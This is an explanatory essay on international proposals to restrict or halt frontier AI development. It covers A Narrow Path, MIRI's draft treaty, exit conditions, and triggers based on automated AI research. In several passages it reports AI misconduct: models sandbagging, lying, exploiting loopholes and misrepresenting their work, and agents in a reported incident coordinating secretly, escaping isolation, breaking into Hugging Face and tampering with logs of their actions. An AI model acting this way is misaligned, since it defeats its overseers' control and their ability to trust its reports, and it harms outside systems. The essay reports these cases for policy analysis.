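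Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. A search program might train 200 small models with different settings and keep the best. This can improve the final model considerably, but the ban does not cover the program if people wrote it. Some search programs also fit a statistical model to the results so far to predict which settings to try next. Under a literal reading, that statistical model is a found system too, although it is a routine tool that poses no danger of an intelligence explosion. A language model choosing the same settings would certainly be a found system. The ban could therefore treat three programs differently even though they do the same job.

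A developer may train a small model on answers written by a larger one to get a cheaper, less capable product. The ban probably applies because the small model improves, but this does not start the loop of AI improving AI that *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent. The risk is greater when a model's output helps train a more capable successor. The Beijing statement separates these cases better because its rule on new systems covers only those with abilities similar to or greater than those of the model that creates them. Neither text addresses developers who unknowingly collect machine-written pages from the web as training data.

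The agent most clearly breaches the ban. The case of the engineer who clicks "approve" without checking is hard to decide under the Beijing wording but easy here, because the ban depends on what the AI did, and approval does not reduce the AI's role. A regulator would have more trouble with an agent that only runs experiments designed by people, because running them may take most of the research time but require few of the ideas.

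By 2026, at least one of these activities had become normal practice. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is the company's own, and some of that code is presumably unrelated to improving models. But if the share is nearly as high for training and research code, a regulator would find it hard to call Claude's role minor. IFP, an American think tank, examined a 2026 letter in which employees of leading AI companies claimed that their industry was close to fully automating AI research. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but less understanding of how much that would speed up AI development.

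The ban has therefore become harder for governments to accept. In 2024, a government would mostly have asked its developers to forgo a future way of working, but now it would be asking them to give up tools their engineers use all day.

An alternative is to allow the work under conditions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes four safeguards for developers whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. One is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested. "Significantly" is no more precise than "major", but a regulator's mistake would do less harm. A developer wrongly included would have to understand its systems better but could continue its work.

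### How a regulator could detect a breach

Regulators who monitor large data centres for unlicensed training would not detect a breach of the ban on AI that improves AI, because a training run uses the same chips and electricity whether a person or an AI system designed it. A reader of *A Narrow Path* called this the plan's main weakness, arguing that governments cannot easily block algorithmic improvements by monitoring data centres.

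Inspectors would need access to the developer's records. Version-control systems keep a history of every change to a program and could record which changes an AI made. Logs of the developer's internal models would show what employees asked them to do. Interviews and protected whistleblowing could reveal work that the developer had left out of its records. If the developer used a rival's model, inspectors could check its records against the rival's logs, but if it ran its own model on its own chips, no other company would have logs of that work.

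A jump in AI spending might give early warning of a breach. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a chart showing that AI spending per researcher, apparently at OpenAI, rose from around 150–165 in July to about 600 by late August. His best guess was that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A rise that large would give an inspector good reason to visit, but it would not prove a breach, since researchers may have spent the money on tasks that the ban allows.

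A proposal on Willison's blog would avoid the question of what counts as a major role. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for research on frontier AI, though others could still do so. Inspectors would have fewer companies to watch, and the leader could not use its own model to extend its lead. The proposal is wrong that this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, because a second laboratory could use the best model to build a better one.

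The vague boundary is a more serious problem because the plan's penalties are severe. A regulator that can prosecute individuals and dissolve companies needs a rule that engineers can apply before they start work. Otherwise, cautious companies would give up legal uses of AI, bolder ones would test the rule's limits, and a regulator unsure of winning in court might not act against them. Drafters could first ban agents that design and run training experiments, which is the clearest case, and extend the ban as inspectors learn to measure other uses of AI to improve AI.

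### What reviewers said

Miotti presented the plan to sympathetic audiences in its first weeks. He discussed the dangers of self-improving AI on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024) and joined a webinar panel on the plan. Wood (2024), who chaired the panel, described it soon afterwards in *The Narrow Path*.

The discussion under the launch post was more critical. The critic who doubted the value of the ban also posted there, saying that a less burdensome plan with more emphasis on reacting to events would be more appealing. The authors replied that limiting the ban to found systems made it much less burdensome, since it now applied to a very small subset of AI activities and left most harmless software alone. Another reader asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. As worded, it would.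 The definition exempts ordinary software written by people, but not the language models that the dispute was about.

Another reader checked the claims in the introduction and judged about half of them accurate. For example, *A Narrow Path* supported its claim that people can create AI that rivals humanity by citing an article about someone who gave ChatGPT an IQ test in March 2023. The reader thought the claim was likely true but could not be defended from that source. This is a fair complaint about a document meant to persuade governments, though it has little bearing on whether the policies would work.

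In June 2025, the research organisation Apart Research held an event where participants looked for faults in the plan. One entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), conceded that even its own recommendations could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer praised it for pointing out problems such as sandbagging (a model performing worse in tests than it could) and the lack of incentives to join the treaty in Phase 0.

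Another participant doubted that China could supply the independent regulators the plan relies on. Local officials might also protect a successful AI company. Officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling air quality monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. This participant recommended requiring competence and outside verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, which admits international inspectors.

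The same review criticised the order of the phases. The plan does not deal with states that break their promises until Phase 1, although a state could cheat from the first day of Phase 0. China might comply while it needs foreign chips but have less reason to once it can make its own. The United States depends less on foreign suppliers, so it may have little reason to join. Offering access to chips, markets and the results of GUARD from the start would give both countries more to lose, but it would mean building part of Phase 1 before Phase 0 was complete.

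ControlAI has since turned from the three-phase plan to a simpler demand. *Designing the DIP* presents the group's Direct Institutional Plan, which applies the principles of *A Narrow Path* to preventing the development of superintelligence. ControlAI criticizes other plans as partial, secretive, slow and undemocratic. It has also drafted a bill for the UK, and Miotti now asks governments for an outright prohibition. Legislators can understand a prohibition more easily than a rule about who designs training experiments, but to enforce it they would still have to decide which research leads to superintelligence and how much of that research AI systems may do.

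## Agreements to halt before superintelligence

ControlAI demands an outright prohibition that would begin at once and end when a condition is met, whereas the restrictions in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would begin when a condition is met. A government considering a halt like ControlAI's needs to know what would count as evidence of safety and who would judge it. Drafters have so far written dozens of pages about the restrictions but very little about how to lift them.

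### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions are met: a broad consensus among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong support from the public.

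The same institute organised the March 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause for at least six months. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the new text asks for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. The ban could be lifted, but only once enough people agreed that it should be.

More than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, backed the Statement at its launch, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 the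 Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. Its author, the blogger Zvi, signed because he wants nobody to build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying is very low, though not zero, but another signatory might insist on proof. The Statement is therefore open to the objection a critic raised against the Global Call for AI Red Lines, that people who sign the same text may want different things.

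Both exit conditions are also hard to check. The Statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many dissenters a broad consensus can include, or which countries' publics must agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that data on public support for limiting AI are sparse in most countries, so nobody could currently tell whether the second condition holds for much of the world.

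### What MIRI's draft would restrict

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that adds much of the detail missing from the Statement. In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues present it as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. Article I would bar states from developing superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances towards it.

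The United States and China would lead the coalition, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow. They estimate that without enforcement elsewhere, a US–China pact would hold for only a couple of years before the next country caught up.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
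| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The last rule aims to prevent large modifications to existing models because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and governments could not recall the many that developers had released for anyone to download. The technical body that runs the agreement from day to day could exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

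Anyone with chips that had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move their chips to a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, and operators would have to switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

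The figure of 16 chips is a compromise, because a lower one would be safer but harder to enforce. MIRI estimates that a hidden cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think authorities could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

The two-year estimate holds only if algorithms do not improve. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, two years later the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about 81 days. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

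The proposed restrictions also cover research into more capable or much cheaper ways to train general AI, ways to spread training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. The technical body would either classify such research as controlled and monitor it, or ban it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

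To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Monitoring that many people might be manageable. But they concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI unnoticed, and that the limits on chips would not stop them.

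Any party could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host state would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI relies instead on each government's intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom parties would offer asylum. The weakness is serious because these two countries have the most to hide, though this arrangement may be the most that either government would accept.

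### Force, and the price of leaving

Article XII allows any party to act against a state or group, including one outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Parties should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they could not use the attack to take territory or replace a government.

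Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats implicit. They state the threats openly because they think clear threats deter better and written limits make abuse less likely. The article cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter.

Sanctions may be too slow to enforce the draft's limits. Suppose a company in a country outside the agreement begins a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about half of what DeepSeek-R1 took, but under the draft the run would be presumed to aim at superintelligence. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s could finish it in less than three days, well before sanctions had any effect. Article XII lets governments skip the gentler measures in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, and with runs this fast they could end up doing so routinely.

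The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Parties promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but countries that never joined have not promised this.

A party could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and Article XII would continue to apply to it. MIRI found little precedent for such conditions but included them to reduce the chance that an attack on the departing country would be necessary. It concedes that leaving is hard to deter, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. A great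 power determined to leave could refuse to hand over its chips, so governments might also install switches to permanently disable each other's clusters.

### The earlier treaty from the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* preceded MIRI's draft and appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The two drafts share the compute limits, the 16-chip rule, the protective actions and the terms for leaving, and differ mainly in who governs.

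| | The book's treaty | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if a new international agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
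| Information about declared training | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation | The United States and China receive all of it |
| Research on AI other than machine learning | Restricted in general | Restricted if it would advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Amendments | Every party must accept them | The council must agree |

The book's version resembles a UN agency, while the later one is closer to a pact between two powers that others may join. The change affects how the halt could be loosened. In the book's treaty, the agency's head could propose a higher compute limit, and if the council failed to reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could raise the limit over American and Chinese objections, unless the change was large enough to count as an amendment. Neither country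 would be likely to sign on those terms.

### Who could end the halt

MIRI's draft agreement has unlimited duration, and none of its fifteen articles sets a condition for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues discuss the end of the halt only in their accompanying paper, and say the details remain open to debate. The conditions they suggest are a record of success in alignment, an established consensus that the alignment methods work, controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders could add other requirements, such as a solution to mass unemployment.

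The list does not include public support, which is one of the Statement's two conditions. Under the draft, the governments on the Executive Council could lift the halt without consulting the public in any country, including their own. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their recommendations.

The consensus rule makes the halt harder to lift than to weaken. If researchers found more efficient methods despite the ban, the limit would have to fall to have the same effect. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. One government could therefore keep the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP by withholding approval, while models under that limit became steadily more capable.

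### Linking the exit to the aim

Finke's July 2026 paper, subtitled *Objectives and Exit*, addresses the neglected question of when to relax or end an agreement to halt AI development. It assumes an agreement with a compute limit like MIRI's, signed by China and the members of NATO but not by some weaker AI developers. The parties cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the compute limit, perhaps in several steps, and meeting a termination condition would end the agreement.

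Finke wants agreements designed so that states are more likely to leave because the agreement has achieved its purpose, and less likely to leave because they no longer want to wait. This requires the parties to agree on why they are limiting AI, as well as on the limit. A government that fears rogue AI might be satisfied by progress in alignment, while one that fears unemployment would see no reason to relax the limit. Companies would also work to satisfy the wording of any condition for lifting the limit, whatever its purpose, and opponents of AI might try to keep the condition from being met even after the danger had passed.

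Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. Finke then rated seven possible arrangements on accuracy (whether they track the real risk), sovereignty (how much freedom they leave to governments), verifiability (whether parties can tell when they apply), and precedent (how well they have worked in past treaties).

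| Arrangement | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
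| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

In Finke's judgement, accuracy matters most, and only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, scores high on it. But nobody has turned preparedness into a usable test. An expert council could estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled.

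A treaty that relied on a technical test to decide when to relax its limits could relax them too early. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

Incidents are easier to count, but a low count under the restrictions would be weak evidence of what would happen without them. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause incidents on purpose.

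Finke therefore recommends restricting AI now and deciding later when to lift the restrictions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states committed to research before they knew which measures to adopt. Unlike that treaty, which imposed no binding cuts in emissions, Finke's would limit training from the start.

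Unlike in MIRI's draft, deadlock would favour governments that want the halt to end. Such a government could reject every proposed condition and wait at most five years for the halt to expire. Developers could spend the final year preparing to race. Finke suggests that a subset of the signatories could be enough to approve the conditions, but any subset would have to include the United States and China to be credible, and either of them might be the one rejecting the conditions. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

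The two plans also respond differently to an outsider that starts to catch up. Finke would let members withdraw with four months' notice so that they could stay ahead, though this might restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. MIRI would make a departing state give up its chips and would rely on Article XII to stop the outsider, which might require members to go to war.

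### The argument for stopping early

Scher and colleagues' case for halting now has four premises:

1. Superintelligence might kill everyone, and even a 10% chance of that is unacceptable.
2. Developers are unlikely to solve alignment before they build it.
3. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous.
4. Stopping is much easier before that point than after it.

The first premise relies on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Such figures are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because even a 1% chance would be far higher than the risks that nuclear regulators accept.

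To support the second premise, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still jailbreak the leading models, and some models lie or exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that developers cannot yet guarantee how their models behave, though they don't show how hard it would be to align a superintelligence.

The third premise is the main reason to prefer a halt over a dormant obligation, because a trigger works only if testers can recognise the danger in time. The commentary on the book's treaty says that governments might prefer smaller steps that preserve the option of stopping later, but advises against this because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

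Uncertainty about how capable AI can become before it is dangerous supports a safety margin, but doesn't show how large that margin should be. The same uncertainty would have justified a halt at GPT-3 in 2020, and the world has survived several more powerful generations since. MIRI can answer that the next generation could still be dangerous, and that people could recover from delayed benefits but not from extinction.

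A harder problem is that people who can't tell how near the danger is also can't tell when it has passed. The argument for a temporary halt therefore also depends on the assumption that research during the halt will make AI's risks easier to measure. Without that assumption, the third premise supports a permanent ban.

MIRI's draft agreement mostly controls the training of new models and lets people keep using old ones. If the halt came after a model could already cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people used that model, which is more intrusive and perhaps impossible. With a later halt, more chips would also have spread around the world, and governments would have had more time to build secret data centres.

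In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, and they thought their draft agreement would be sufficient if governments implemented it immediately. Nine months later, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing most of the company's code. This supports their warning about delay, but also makes it less certain that the draft would still be enough.

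### Objections and replies

One objection Scher and colleagues anticipate is that a short halt would be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. They reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This shows that relying on AI systems could fail, which is all they claim, but not that decades of human research would succeed.

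Another objection is that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, so governments need not search for those already sold. MIRI replies convincingly that the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the world's total. By the estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand hidden H100s could complete it in about 12 days, however many newer chips inspectors were watching.

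Some people would prefer defences to a halt, since that is how societies handle most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues respond that it may be infeasible to defend against some weapons, possibly including biological ones, and that attackers may get better tools first even where defenders would eventually win.

The draft also gives governments new powers to watch researchers and centralise computing, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the alternative worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might hold unrivalled power. This comparison will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon, since those who think it is distant would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

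Other critics might find the draft too lenient. If governments destroyed AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. MIRI's draft would leave the chips intact so that people can keep using existing AI, and would rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement to prevent a sudden breakout.

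The most common objection is that governments would never agree. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, replies that many policies lack political support until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss or under public pressure. To show how governments might get there, Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
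2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful AI systems each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence safely.

The sketch has no criterion for when the fifth stage is complete, so it also lacks an exit condition. The early stages are easier to defend because they require little of either government and because a dormant treaty would need the same chip records and channels. But developers could still train larger models until the fourth stage, and by MIRI's own argument the danger point could come before then.

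## Automated AI research as a trigger

MIRI wants a halt now because it thinks nobody can tell in advance when AI will become dangerous. Several proposals from 2026 focus on automated AI research, which could leave governments less time to act once they saw the danger. Earlier texts, such as *A Narrow Path* and the Beijing statement, mostly proposed forbidding or restricting such research. It could also serve as a trigger, with companies free to automate their research up to an agreed point, after which governments would make them slow down or stop.

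### Less time between warning and danger

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of human experts once AI systems match those experts at today's running costs. These systems would help build better ones, which would enlarge the workforce again. A company can also put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes years to reach its data centres.

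Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so progress would speed up only if this growing workforce outpaced diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues express this balance in a simple model as r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles with each doubling of total research effort. If r is below 1, progress slows even when AI does all the research. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. With r at 1.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency would take about 79% as long as the one before.

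An analysis that Chan and colleagues cite puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Treaty procedures designed for today's pace of AI research would be too slow if automation greatly accelerated it. The hypothetical clause quoted earlier gives states 14 days to halt large training runs. If research moved at ten times today's pace, developers could make as much progress in those 14 days as they now make in 140.

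Automating AI research could also make it harder for those responsible to respond. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that automation may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within AI companies and society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the skills they need to check it, and that a misaligned system could sabotage its successors. Companies use research-automating systems internally first, so outsiders might not notice the change.

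The acceleration may never happen. The estimates of r rest on limited data, and researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them. The little evidence available suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if those tests need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do. A trigger based on research automation could therefore stop useful work because of a danger that never arrives. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, which is also how a dormant obligation works.

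### Four possible triggers

A trigger based on AI's share of research depends heavily on how that share is measured. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, still far below the 80% reported earlier for code. A 50% threshold would have been met if it measured code, but not if it measured research and development.

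As with the coding assistant discussed earlier, AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the team would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 80% to raise it fivefold. Anthropic ran into this limit when human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

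**The measured speed-up of progress** is closer to what people fear. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. By November, METR had found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The 26% figure alone would not explain so large a speed-up. Perhaps AI also helps with work that people lead, or its share has risen since August.

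It is hard to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, because it is also adding staff and chips. OpenAI's threshold, described earlier, avoids this problem by comparing progress with the 2024 pace, but a company could then trigger it by buying more chips. It would also trigger late, because after three months at five times the 2024 pace, the company would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

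**Length of tasks AI completes unaided.** METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model reached "at least" 16 hours. METR says longer results are unreliable with its current tasks, so a treaty with a trigger at 40 hours, a working week, would need new tests first.

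A safety institute with access to a model could repeat such tests without knowing how the developer organises its research. But the tests measure only what a model can do on selected tasks, and Chan and colleagues note that a model that does well on benchmarks does not always make people more productive. If a model fails half the time, someone still has to find its mistakes.

No published evidence shows that an AI has built its successor without people. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems still cheat, misrepresent their work and need human help with some tasks. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The nearest example Chan and colleagues give is a far easier task than building a frontier model. An automated system devised research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of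 a leading conference.

Automated AI research has the clearest meaning of the proposed triggers, but it would take effect last, when the feared loop of AI improving AI is already running. A company could also avoid setting it off by keeping one engineer to approve the AI's work.

The table applies illustrative thresholds to the evidence available by the end of November 2026.

| Illustrative trigger | Latest evidence | Would it have fired? | Who measured it |
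|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes half of a leading developer's code | Over 80% at Anthropic, May | Yes | Anthropic |
| AI does a quarter of a developer's research with only high-level supervision | 26% at Anthropic, August | Yes, just | Anthropic |
| AI does half of that research | 26% at Anthropic, August | Not by August | Anthropic |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Nearly doubled at Anthropic, November | Not quite | METR |
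| Progress is five times as fast as in 2024, for several months | No published finding of this kind | Apparently not | The developers |
| A model completes 16-hour tasks half the time | "At least" 16 hours | Yes | METR |
| A model completes 40-hour tasks half the time | Beyond METR's reliable range | Unknown | Nobody yet |
| AI builds its successor without people | Systems still need human help | Apparently not | Mostly the developers |

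Negotiators could therefore agree that automated research should be the trigger and still disagree about whether it had already been met. They would also find it hard to predict when a given threshold would be reached. The share of Anthropic's research that AI does rose by an average of five percentage points a month between March and August, but two data points are too few to show whether it is growing linearly or exponentially. Linear growth would bring it to half in January 2027, while exponential growth would have brought it to half in September 2026.

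### Who holds the evidence

Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues found that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI to develop AI or do not specify what to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

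A treaty would change companies' incentives when they publish figures on how much of their research AI does. At present, a high figure suggests to customers and investors that a company is ahead. If a high figure could stop the company's research, its managers would have a reason to count less of the work as automated, for example by classing an AI's work as "assistance" because a person had approved the plan. Even if today's figures are honest, they may be a poor guide to what companies would report under a treaty.

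Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require standard reports on three matters:

- **How likely an explosion is.** Companies would report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and how far compute, data or slow training runs hold them back.
- **Whether one has begun.** Indicators would include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvement in algorithms.
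- **How well people oversee the work.** Companies would explain who decides to use AI more widely in research, where it influences important decisions, and what has gone wrong.

Governments could also place independent auditors inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors. METR's November finding suggests that an outside body can measure a speed-up, though it presumably needed Anthropic's cooperation. A treaty might work best with two triggers. The first would be a result on task length, which is easy to repeat and would lead to auditors entering the company. The second would be the speed-up they measured there, which would determine whether restrictions began. The two sides could still dispute what progress would have been without AI, but both could see the company's records.

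### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

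They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that society might need more time for security measures and oversight, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In June, Anthropic had called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development for much the same reason.

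According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, the letter's signatories think their companies may be close to automating AI research and want a coordinated, verifiable slowdown to be possible if that happens. The letter contains no trigger, and the signatories did not specify how much automation would justify the slowdown or who would declare it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and stressed that it was for future mechanisms, not an immediate change of pace. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps in deference to the US regulatory climate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the letter's significance to how many of the people building AI now agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

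The vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures, as it did for the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It also lets a government grant the request by funding verification research without ever agreeing on when to use the results. Still, the signatories are right to put verification first, since it has to be ready before any trigger is met.

### Amodei's two essays

By September, Amodei was calling for more than preparation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly by helping to build the next generation. This is compatible with Anthropic's failure to find a sustained twofold speed-up, since the acceleration might have been smaller or too recent to count as sustained. But a word like "drastically" would leave much open to dispute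 in a treaty.

His other reason was an incident in July. OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over many of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

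He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
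3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei doesn't tie his three steps to a trigger event, because he thinks the warning has already come. Only the third step resembles a treaty, and it is the least developed of the three. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China would therefore be negotiating a slowdown with governments that openly intended to stay ahead of it.

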